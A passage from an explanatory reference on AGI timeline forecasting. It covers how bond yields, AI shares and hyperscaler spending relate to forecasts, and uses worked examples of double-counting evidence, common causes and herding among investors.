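Other measures of how much AI helps researchers also have problems. METR (2026) reported in February that many programmers had declined to join its latest trial because they didn't want to work without AI. They may gain the most from AI, so the trial probably underestimated the effect. Surveys may overestimate it. In a May review, METR found that Anthropic's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried using code output instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

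Outsiders can't settle the question because they have seen only part of the evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That reason is believable, but the redactions leave forecasters relying on METR's judgment.

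In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research at "not yet" a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. Forecasters and investors who read only the public version in August could not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

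METR's conclusion reached both investors and forecasters on November 5. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported it that day, and Anthropic sold its shares to the public later that month. The AI Futures Project published its new dates within five days. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment had led many people to shorten their timelines. Anyone who then bought shares because of METR's finding was reacting to the same evidence as the forecasters.

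### What customers and suppliers know

Forecasters usually see total revenue, but they rarely see whether the same customers keep paying. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year. One keeps 95% of the revenue from its existing customers each year, while the other keeps 50% and replaces the rest with revenue from companies trying AI for the first time. The first developer's models are probably doing useful work, while the second may be selling mostly to customers who are only trying AI out.

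Some of this information does become public, as it did in Anthropic's prospectus. A forecaster could use such figures to check whether benchmark gains carry over to real jobs. But filings come out late and usually combine many customers into one total.

A chip supplier's orders for 2028 give forecasters some evidence of how much compute developers will have that year, which is an input to any compute-based forecast. The orders are useful for this even if the supplier has no opinion on AGI and the forecaster doesn't know why the customers placed them.

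The largest spenders can see both kinds of private evidence. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft train their own models, and Alphabet and Microsoft also sell cloud computing. Their managers can compare unreleased models with customers' orders before setting a budget.

### Circular evidence

Forecasters and investors also use each other's evidence. The AI Futures Project uses spending to forecast compute, and Sequoia used METR's chart to argue for investing in agents. Aschenbrenner was a forecaster before he became a fund manager. A forecaster who expected AGI sooner because of his fund's purchases would be counting Aschenbrenner's opinion as market evidence.

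Sarma and colleagues discuss this problem more carefully in the body of their review than in its summary. They first treat large technology firms' spending as an implicit forecast of AGI, but then point out that the biggest investors often make the boldest claims about timelines. This creates "a circularity in which corporate forecasts and capital allocation reinforce each other." A company that predicts early AGI has a reason to spend heavily, and its spending makes the prediction look more credible.

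This describes OpenAI and Anthropic better than it does Amazon or Microsoft, whose leaders justify their budgets by pointing to customers. But some of those customers are AI developers, so the circularity can also affect companies whose own leaders make no forecast.

Sarma and colleagues also argue that high spending may reflect the structure of the market, in which a few hyperscalers control a great deal of capital and have few other investments that look as attractive. Suppose a dollar spent on data centers returns $2.00 if demand for AI takes off and $0.90 if it doesn't. A company that could earn $1.05 elsewhere should build if it sees at least a 14% chance that demand takes off. If it could earn $1.20 elsewhere, it should require at least a 27% chance. An outsider who sees the company build can't tell which threshold it used, so the same spending could reflect a belief that the chance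 is 14% or that it is 27%.

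## Do markets and forecasts move on the same news?

If forecasters and investors rely on the same evidence, the release of a surprisingly good model should move AGI forecasts earlier and, in the same weeks, change the prices of assets that depend on AI's future. Economists have tested this most thoroughly with US government bonds. Few investors buy these as a bet on AI, but economic theory makes a clearer prediction about bonds than about shares.

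### What interest rates should do

A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until the government repays it. A bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $67.56 at a yield of 4% and $68.21 at 3.9%, so a lower yield means a higher price. The real interest rate is the yield after inflation. Investors can read it from the yields on TIPS, US Treasury bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

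Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to cause an enormous boom or to kill everyone. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have even less. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer more. Without uncertainty, the simplest model gives

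r = ρ + g / σ

where r is the real rate, ρ is people's impatience (including their chance of dying), g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%.

Actual rates are nowhere near that. In March 2026 the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He concluded that financial markets were not predicting explosive growth "with any strong degree of confidence."

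The careful wording is justified, because a modest chance of explosive growth would barely raise long-term interest rates. Suppose the 30-year real rate would be 2% without AI, and investors see a chance p that growth jumps to 30% a year for the last 20 years of the bond's life. If it did, they would be about 190 times richer when the government repaid them, so the money would be worth almost nothing to them. This possibility would raise the yield by about −ln(1 − p) / 30. A 10% chance adds only 0.35 percentage points, while a 50% chance adds 2.3. In this example, a rate of 2.75% fits a 20% chance of explosive growth, so a rate that low doesn't show that investors dismiss the possibility.

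Uncertainty can also lower real rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. To account for this, Chow and colleagues subtract Var / (2σ²) from the formula, where Var is the variance of growth. Suppose news about AI raises expected growth from 2% to 3% but widens its standard deviation from 2 to 16 percentage points. With the same ρ and σ as before, the real rate falls from 2.98% to 2.72%, even though expected growth is higher.

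Share prices are harder still to interpret. A boom would raise companies' profits, but it would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them, and extinction would make shares worthless.

### Yields around 30 model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies changes in yields rather than their level. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around these releases by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the models. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week early.

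Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so a single day can fall just after one release and just before another. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. They ran it with windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side of each release.

Bond yields respond to many things besides AI, so a permutation test estimates how often a drop this large would happen by chance. A computer picks random trading days as fake release dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and repeats the analysis 5,000 times. If 100 of the 5,000 fake sets (2%) show a drop at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 4%. The 2% is doubled because a large rise would also have counted as a finding.

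The permutation test assumes that releases fall at random within each year, but they may cluster because a company may hurry out a model when a rival has just released one. The time-shift test keeps the real release dates, including any clusters, and shifts the history of yields up to 199 trading days earlier or later. It assumes that changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout the period. It also needs so much data from after each release that Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out the last eight releases.

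### Yields and the AGI date

Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether the median date on Metaculus's "strong" AGI question moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13) around the time of the release. They corrected the p-values in the table for testing many maturities at once.

| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
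| All 30 | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with an earlier AGI date | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with an earlier AGI date | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with a later AGI date | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with a later AGI date | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All 30, ranked | Rank correlation | 0.003 | 0.441 |

Yields fell around the releases that brought the AGI date forward, and showed no clear change around the others. This doesn't prove that the two groups of releases differ, because noise could hide a real effect in the second group. For a more direct test of whether bond investors and forecasters respond to the same news, Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the AGI date moved and again by how far yields moved, then calculated the rank correlation between the two orders. A correlation of 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. With the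 shorter window, the correlation for ten-year bonds was 0.50 for ordinary Treasuries and 0.61 for TIPS, meaning that yields tended to fall more when the AGI date moved earlier by more.

The correlation for ordinary ten-year Treasuries dropped from 0.50 to 0.15 with the longer window. A longer window includes more unrelated news, but doubling the unrelated variation in yields would lower the correlation only to about 0.38. The rest of the drop could be chance, since a correlation across 30 releases has a margin of error of nearly 0.4 either way. The result for the shorter window could also have been partly luck.

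The rank test's p-value of 0.003 is also too small, because the test treats the 30 releases as independent even though some came out almost together. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out two days apart, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini came out a day apart. The windows in each pair cover almost the same days, so the test counts nearly the same movements in yields and in the forecast twice.

Yields still fell around the 17 releases when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they looked at 2024 and 2025 separately. Leaving out any single release made little difference, but leaving out certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant.

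Yields didn't rise around the other 13 releases, which is odd if those releases were bad news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that they weren't. On another Metaculus question, forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of human-level AI before 2040 by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases and 0.5 points around the 13. Most of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because forecasters later put the chance above 95% and had little room to raise it.

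The same method showed no consistent movement in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* reports that an earlier version of the study, with 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, found modest rises in the S&P 500. For Nvidia, the lack of a result is only weak evidence that the releases had no effect. If its shares typically move 3% a day, random movement over 61 trading days has a standard deviation of about 23%. The standard deviation of the average over 17 releases is still nearly 6%, so even an average gain of 10% could look like chance.

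The best statistical evidence that forecasts and markets respond to the same news therefore comes from Treasury bonds, whose buyers mostly have no say in how many data centers are built.

### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

Taken literally, the standard model implies that investors became more pessimistic about growth. If the real rate moves by two points for every point of expected growth, the average release cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points, most of the growth a rich country can normally expect. Alternatively, the average release cut the yearly chance investors assign to an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi consider both figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

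Long-term ordinary Treasuries gained more than inflation-protected ones (TIPS), so extreme outcomes can't explain all of the price changes. Both kinds of bond would be worthless after extinction, so a lower chance of it should raise their prices in the same proportion. The difference suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation.

Investors might instead expect growth to benefit other people. For example, suppose workers consume $60 of every $100 the economy produces and the owners of AI companies consume $40. AI then raises output to $150, but workers' consumption falls to $45. Workers who expect this save more, and if they save mainly in safe bonds, yields fall while the economy grows by half. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a similar model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and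 the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reached the opposite result with a different model. In that model, households' wealth when AI arrives determines how much of the automated labor they control, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. Blockworks quotes Maresca as writing that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities." If so, a change in yields can't show whether investors expect AGI sooner without other evidence of which model is closer to the truth.

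Faster growth could also make the government's debt safer, because it raises tax revenue much more than government spending, as Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully took it into account. By that estimate, the 0.09-point fall in ten-year yields that they cite requires only about 0.013 points of extra annual productivity growth, which is much easier to believe than a collapse in growth expectations. But if investors thought US debt had become safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen too, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price.

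Andrews and Farboodi also consider a savings glut, since AI profits go largely to wealthy people, who save much of their income. They cite the economist Ricardo Caballero for this mechanism. However, the latest abstract of Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) says that optimism raises real rates while companies build, and that rates are lower only once the economy has much more capital. That timing fits poorly with the finding that yields on TIPS fell most at short maturities around the 17 releases.

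### Open-weight models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended an earlier version of the study to 47 releases, including 23 of open-weight models. Over 15 trading days on either side of a closed model's release, 30-year Treasury yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points. Around open-weight releases they rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points, though the evidence for the rise is weaker. Across all releases, the average change was close to zero.

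Metaculus forecasts moved about equally around both kinds of release. So if the opposite movements in yields are real, changes in when people expect AGI can't be the main cause. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who profits from AI, or that open models lead many more firms to borrow for their own AI projects.

Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that moved the AGI date earlier and those that moved it later. This seems to conflict with the rank correlation, but both results may hold if open and closed releases have opposite effects, because mixing them would hide a link among closed ones. Björkegren's estimates for closed releases alone point in the same direction as Andrews and Farboodi's, but they are extremely imprecise. Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample and still found lower yields when the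 AGI date moved earlier, though the result was less statistically significant.

### Four episodes

Individual episodes add information about companies' budgets, which the bond studies leave out. The forecasts in the table come from different people using different definitions, so only dates within the same row are comparable.

| Episode | AI shares | Spending plans | Timeline forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
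| Reports of a scaling slowdown, November 2024 | Nvidia fell 0.8% on the day of its results | The five hyperscalers spent 69% more in 2025 than in 2024 | Metaculus median for AGI: 2031 in December 2024 |
| DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 | Nvidia fell 17% in a day | Alphabet planned $75 billion for 2025, up from about $52 billion in 2024 | Amodei: 2026 or 2027, both before and after |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Nvidia changed little the next day | Alphabet's plan for 2025 rose from $85 billion in July to $91–93 billion in October | Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*: 2028 in April, around 2030 in November |
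| Better coding agents, 2026 | AI shares rose strongly, then dropped in July | Amazon's plan for 2026 rose from $200 billion to $220 billion | AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027, as of November |

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next model had improved less than earlier ones. When Nvidia announced its results eleven days later, investors asked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether scaling had stalled. He said scaling was continuing but was no longer enough, and that developers had found "two other ways to scale," according to Sherwood News. One was to let models reason for longer, which also needs chips, so even investors who believed the reports had no clear reason to expect lower chip sales. Nvidia's shares fell less than 2% in after-hours trading (McKenna, 2024, *Wall Street avoids Nvidia selloff after blowout earnings call*). They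 had risen more than 20% over the previous two months, according to Business Reporter.

Many users complained about GPT-5 after its release, and there was talk of a slowdown at OpenAI, according to Futuriom's *NVIDIA Slams AI Bubble Talk, Market Talks Back* (2025). Nvidia's shares fell 3.5% on August 19, twelve days after the release. By then Altman had said that investors were overexcited about AI, and a widely read MIT report had found that most companies' AI pilots earned nothing, so it's impossible to say how much of the fall was due to GPT-5. Between April and November, Kokotajlo pushed his forecast back by about two years, while Alphabet raised its budget. This is the clearest case of a forecaster and a large spender moving in opposite directions.

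In 2026, forecasts, budgets and the value of AI developers mostly moved together. Anthropic's private valuation more than doubled between February and May, while its coding agents brought in new revenue. But AI shares dropped in July with no sign that progress had slowed, and the AI Futures Project kept moving its forecasts earlier. Shares had also fallen in February, after the research firm Citrini published a fictional memo from 2028 in which AI destroys white-collar jobs and consumer spending collapses. The memo contained no new measurement of what AI could do, so if it caused the fall, it did so by changing what investors expected AI's success to do to other companies.

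### DeepSeek and the chip makers

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 as an open-weight model on January 20, 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model, and DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost under $6 million. On January 27, Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value, then a record for one day.

An AGI forecaster would see cheaper training as good news about progress, but it might reduce Nvidia's sales. If a developer needs a tenth as many chips to train the same model and doesn't train anything else, its order falls by 90%. But if lower costs lead developers and customers to do 15 times as much with AI, orders rise by half. Investors had to guess which effect would be larger, and on January 27 they feared that orders would fall.

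Investors' reaction also matters to the forecaster. In the hypothetical example at the start of this reference, AGI needed 10,000 times today's effective compute, which developers reached in 5.7 years at fivefold growth a year. Suppose a new method suddenly makes training ten times as efficient. Developers then need only a further 1,000-fold increase, which takes 4.3 years at the same growth rate. But if the news scares investors into freezing the budget, effective compute grows only 2.5-fold a year and the increase takes 7.5 years, so the discovery delays AGI by almost two years.

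AI spending didn't freeze after Nvidia's shares crashed. Alphabet announced its much larger 2025 budget eight days later and ended up spending $91 billion, more than it had planned. In an essay published the week of the crash, Amodei argued that developers put the savings from cheaper training into smarter models because those models are worth so much. He still expected AI smarter than almost all people in 2026 or 2027. Anyone who inferred from the crash that AI spending was about to fall would have been wrong, and the crash wasn't a good reason to think AGI was further away.

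The DeepSeek release also shows how hard it is to choose a time window for measuring the market's reaction. Someone who tracked Nvidia's share price for three days after the release would have missed the crash.

### How much can four episodes show?

Even if shares and forecasts had moved in the same direction in all four episodes, that would be weak evidence of a link. If each moved up or down at random, this would happen one time in 16. People also remember these episodes partly because shares or opinion moved dramatically, so a fair test would include the many quiet months.

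The episodes show that shares, budgets and forecasts don't always move together, but they can't show how often the three do move together or which of them moves first.

A longer comparison suggests that spending can grow a great deal without making the forecast AGI date earlier. Metaculus's median date was 2031 in December 2024. By March 15, 2026, it was slightly later, at September 2032, according to a page saved by Longterm Wiki. Over the same 15 months, the hyperscalers' planned yearly spending grew to roughly three times its 2024 level. Forecasters may have already expected some of that growth, which would have given them no reason to change the date. But few people in 2024 expected spending to triple in two years, so most of these forecasters either gave the growth little weight or saw bad news elsewhere that offset it.

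### Why prices aren't budgets

Share and bond prices depend on the terms on which investors will hold an asset, while a handful of managers set capital expenditure. A company's shares can fall because it plans to spend more. Meta's fell 11% on October 30, 2025, the day after it said its spending would grow much faster in 2026 and reported a tax charge of almost $16 billion. Zuckerberg kept to the spending plan, so an economist who used Meta's share price to measure its investment would have got the direction wrong.

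Treasury yields are less directly tied to AI budgets, but the two can affect each other. In February 2026 yields fell to their lowest in months, and a strategist at LPL Financial attributed part of the fall to fears about AI and jobs, according to GMT8 Press' *AI anxiety emotion lingers, long-term US bonds are favored by investors*. By September yields were at multiyear highs, and some analysts again partly blamed AI, this time because technology companies were selling so many bonds. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) had made the same connection in June.

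The size of this borrowing effect is in dispute. The investment firm PIMCO thinks the role of AI debt in the rise has been overstated. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that the premium hyperscalers pay over the government's borrowing rate is now closer to that of other solid companies. As hyperscalers' bonds become less like Treasuries, they compete less with Treasuries for buyers. Still, if borrowing for data centers raises yields at all while good news about AI lowers them, an AI boom could leave yields unchanged even if investors had changed their minds about AGI.

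Nvidia's share price changes every second, while hyperscalers usually revise their spending plans four times a year, when they report results. A direct test of whether forecasters and hyperscalers react to the same news would compare those revisions with changes in AGI forecasts over the preceding quarter. Most of the companies report within a week or two of each other, so each quarter would supply roughly one observation, and three years would supply only about 12.

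## What does a shared cause do to a forecast?

About a dozen usable observations are too few to measure how closely forecasters and hyperscalers follow the same news. A forecaster can still work out how much this overlap matters, because the main causal links are fairly clear. Evidence about AI, such as a benchmark result, changes what both investors and forecasters believe. Investors' beliefs, customers' orders and borrowing costs all affect how much investors spend. That spending buys compute, which speeds up AI progress, and the progress produces new evidence for both groups.

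A forecaster who ignores these links may count the same evidence twice or simulate futures in which spending is unrelated to how hard AGI is to build.

### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach worked out the logic of shared causes in a book that appeared in 1956, after his death. Suppose two events, A and B, happen together more often than they would by chance:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

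Reichenbach's common-cause principle is that either one event causes the other or some earlier event C causes both. If neither causes the other, A and B become independent once we know that C happened:

P(A and B, given C) = P(A, given C) × P(B, given C)

The same holds if we know that C didn't happen. Reichenbach said that C "screens off" A from B, as the weather forecast did for the shopkeeper's umbrella order.

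The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes Reichenbach's own example, a theater troupe whose two lead actors usually eat together. On any night there is a 10% chance that the food is bad. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill if the food is bad and a 10% chance if it isn't, so each is ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were unrelated. A manager who hears that the leading man is ill should raise the chance that the leading lady is ill from 17% to 43%. If the manager already knows that the food was bad, her chance of being ill is 80% whether or not the leading man is ill.

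The bond-market results may have this pattern. A forecasting site is unlikely to move the Treasury market, so if yields and AGI forecasts really are correlated, the most likely common cause is news about AI models.

Screening off can fail in two ways that matter for AI spending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when two events have two common causes, knowing about only one of the causes doesn't screen the events off from each other. For example, investors and a forecaster's colleagues might both respond to published benchmarks and to rumors about unreleased models. Someone who has seen only the benchmarks can still learn something about the rumors from what the investors buy.

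It can also fail if the forecaster knows the common cause only roughly. Suppose the forecaster has heard only that a new model "did well", while an investor has read the full results. A very large investment then suggests to the forecaster that the model did very well.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds on whether AI progress will be fast or slow. "Fast" here means that AI improves a lot for each extra unit of compute, so buying more chips doesn't change which kind of world we are in. Then a developer publishes results that are four times as likely in a fast world as in a slow one. The forecaster multiplies the odds:

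1 to 1 × 4 to 1 = 4 to 1

That is an 80% chance of fast progress. Investors read the same results and raise their spending. The table shows three ways the forecaster could respond.

| Treatment of the higher spending | Odds of fast progress | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it as evidence, because it only reflects the published results | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Count it as new evidence worth another 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
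| Count only the investors' private evidence, worth 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

The first answer is right if the investors know nothing else. The second cuts the chance of slow progress from 20% to 6%, although nobody has learned anything new. The mistake gets worse if the forecaster counts each company's budget separately. With five companies that all reacted to the same results, the odds against slow progress would rise to 4,096 to 1.

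The third answer is right if, for example, one investor is a developer with an unreleased model that does well in two-thirds of fast worlds and one-third of slow ones. If the developer raises its budget only when the model does well, the increase is 2-to-1 evidence for a fast world. If the developer doesn't raise its budget after good public news, the forecaster should suspect that the unreleased model did poorly. The odds of a fast world then fall to 2 to 1, or 67%.

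In all three cases, the extra spending still belongs in the forecaster's compute projection.

### Experiments on double-counting

Many people make this mistake even when someone explains the overlap to them. Enke and Zimmermann tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) by asking people to estimate an unknown number and paying them for accuracy. Their 2013 working paper of the same title describes the number as the count of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent, imprecise estimate. One group of participants saw all four. The other group saw computer A's estimate and three reports, and knew that each report was the average of A's estimate and one other computer's.

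In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could work backward to the original estimates, since a report of 10.5 must be the average of 12 and 9. Someone who simply averaged the four numbers would get 9.88, because computer A's estimate of 12 would make up 62.5% of the answer instead of 25%. (The true number was 10, so in this round the mistake happened to help.)

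Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for handling the overlap correctly, to 1, for ignoring it completely. The median score was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the other. Tripling the prize money made almost no difference, and people didn't improve over ten rounds. The mistake also lowered earnings, which averaged 10.25 euros in the group with overlapping reports and 12.92 in the other.

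The median score fell to zero in a simpler version of the task. The 2019 paper also found that directing people's attention to the overlap had large effects. Most participants could do the arithmetic, but many approached the problem the wrong way.

The researchers then had people trade assets whose value was the unknown number. When traders had overlapping reports, prices were too high when computer A's estimate was high and too low when that estimate was low, so competition among traders didn't remove the error. Traders more prone to the mistake earned less.

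In a more realistic test, participants read two newspaper articles with related forecasts of German economic growth, and many again treated the forecasts as independent. Someone who reads about METR's time horizons, then about a venture fund that invested because of them, is in a similar position.

Double-counting can also make people expect AGI too late. If disappointing results are four times as likely under slow progress as under fast progress, they should lower the probability of fast progress from 50% to 20%. Counting them twice would lower it to 6%. A forecaster who double-counts will react too strongly to both good and bad news.

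Professional forecasters may well do better than the study's participants, most of whom were students in Bonn. But the participants knew how much the reports overlapped, while nobody can tell a forecaster how much of Amazon's budget is a response to published benchmarks. The circularity that Sarma and colleagues describe makes the overlap even harder to judge.

### Models that draw difficulty and spending separately

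A problem related to double-counting evidence affects models of the future. Many timeline models use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates an AGI date and repeats this thousands of times. If the computer draws values for the compute that AGI needs and the growth of spending separately, the simulation treats them as unrelated.

Suppose AGI needs either two or four more factors of ten in compute, with equal chances. Spending adds either one factor of ten a year or half a factor, also with equal chances. Dividing the factors needed by the factors added each year gives the years until AGI.

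| Relationship | Years until AGI | Average | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2, 4, 4 or 8, equally likely | 4.5 | 25% | 75% |
| Easy worlds attract fast spending | 2 or 8, equally likely | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Hard worlds attract fast spending | Always 4 | 4 | 0% | 100% |

The separate chances for difficulty and for spending are the same in every row. Only the relationship between them changes, and the chance of AGI within three years ranges from zero to 50% as a result.

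If AI is easy to improve, developers might spend faster because early successes bring in customers and investors. But they might also spend more slowly, either because they need fewer chips, as Nvidia's shareholders feared after DeepSeek's release, or because governments step in to slow them down. If AI is hard to improve, developers might spend faster because they need much larger training runs to stay ahead of their rivals.

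Difficulty and spending are probably less closely linked than in the last two rows. If spending is fast in 70% of easy worlds and slow in 70% of hard ones, AGI has a 35% chance of taking two years, a 30% chance of taking four and a 35% chance of taking eight. A modeler who treated difficulty and spending as independent would understate the chances of both early and late AGI. If spending tends to be faster in hard worlds, the same modeler would overstate both chances.

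The relationship between difficulty and spending also changes what a forecaster should conclude after learning that spending will be fast. If the two are independent, AGI is either two or four years away. If spending is fast only when AGI is easy to build, AGI is two years away, and if spending is fast only when AGI is hard to build, it is four.

A forecaster can consistently ignore a company's latest budget as evidence and still link spending to difficulty in a simulation. The forecaster has already seen the published results behind today's budget, so the budget may add no information. Next year's results will reveal more about how hard AGI is and will also change the budgets that follow, so future spending still depends on difficulty.

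Like GATE, researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model includes such a link. Spending accelerates as AGI gets closer, according to *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. If AGI needs less compute, AI automates work sooner and spending increases sooner. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* defines the "wake-up" date as the date when people recognize AI's economic potential and start to invest more.

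| Percentile in the *Monte Carlo analysis* | Wake-up date | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2026.6 | 2029.1 |
| 50th | 2036.6 | 2043.2 |
| 80th | 2055.3 | 2070.6 |

These dates are outdated because compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, the model's median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

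A modeler can instead keep the random draws and specify how strongly they are correlated. The AI Futures Project did this for two other inputs, how fast AI gets better at coding and how fast it gets better at choosing experiments. Partly as a result, its simulations in which coding is fully automated early also tend to have faster progress afterward. To do the same for spending, a modeler would have to estimate how strongly investors respond to good results, and there is little data on that.

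### Forecasts that help to come true

A forecast can affect the date it predicts if investors act on it. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times as much compute as we have now. Investors who don't expect AGI soon fund a tenfold increase every two years, so it takes six years. If a forecaster persuades them that AGI is three years away, they fund a tenfold increase every year, and AGI arrives in three years. Either forecast would be correct if investors believed it, so to choose between them, the forecaster has to predict what investors will believe as well as study the evidence about AI.

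Believing that AGI is near doesn't reduce the compute it requires. If it requires five more factors of ten, the same optimism brings AGI in five years instead of ten. Investors who expected it in three years may stop funding the work before it arrives, which could delay AGI further.

Faster spending can also produce results that look like evidence that AGI is easy. Suppose AI gains 10 points on some test each time compute grows tenfold. If compute grows tenfold every two years, scores rise by 5 points a year. If investors double the pace, so that compute grows tenfold every year, scores rise by 10 points a year and progress seems to have sped up. The forecaster should expect AGI sooner because compute is growing faster, but has no reason to think AGI needs less compute than before.

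A forecaster who makes both changes counts the spending twice. In the three-factor example, the correct forecast after the increase is three years. If the forecaster also concludes from the apparent speed-up that AGI needs only two more factors of ten, the forecast drops to two years, a year too early. Comparing test scores with compute instead of with dates avoids this mistake.

### Investors who copy one another

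Investors learn from one another's purchases as well as from evidence about AI. Suppose ten investors decide in turn whether to fund AI. Each has a private clue about whether progress will be fast, and the clue is right two-thirds of the time. Each can see the earlier investors' decisions but not their clues.

1. The first investor has a good clue and invests.
2. The second also has a good clue and invests. (With a bad clue, the evidence would be evenly balanced, and we assume the second investor would follow the clue and decline.)
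3. The third can infer that the first two had good clues, which together are worth 4 to 1. Even with a bad clue, the third investor still sees odds of 2 to 1 in favor, and invests.
4. Everyone after that is in the same position as the third, so they all invest whatever their clues are.

The ten investments provide only two clues' worth of information, so a forecaster who started at even odds should end up at 80%. Treating each investment as a separate clue would give odds of 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. If many such groups of investors took turns deciding, about one in five of those that formed a herd would make the wrong decision.

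Everyone in this example reasons correctly. Enke and Zimmermann describe a model by Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin in which investors instead assume that each earlier purchase reveals a separate clue. They get more confident with each purchase, although the later ones add no information. Herds then form in many situations where careful investors would not copy one another.

Actual investors reveal more than a yes or a no, because they choose how much to spend and some explain why. A refusal can also be more informative than another investment. After two investments, a third investor who reasons correctly would decline only if their private evidence favored slow progress by more than 4 to 1.

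### When spending falls

Spending can fall because money becomes harder to borrow, or because AI disappoints. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* includes investor sentiment among the most credible reasons AI development could depart from its current trend before 2030. Bengio and colleagues write that companies may cut their investment sharply if it fails to produce revenue. Training compute would then grow more slowly than its recent rate of fivefold a year, and further gains would depend more on better algorithms.

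Suppose again that AGI is equally likely to need two or four more factors of ten in compute. Investors were going to fund one factor of ten a year, but now they will fund one every two years.

| Situation | Chance that AGI needs only two factors | Average years until AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending doesn't fall | 50% | 3.0 |
| A credit shock cuts spending | 50% | 6.0 |
| Disappointing AI results, worth 4 to 1, cut spending | 20% | 7.2 |
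| The forecaster counts those results again when spending falls | 6% | 7.8 |

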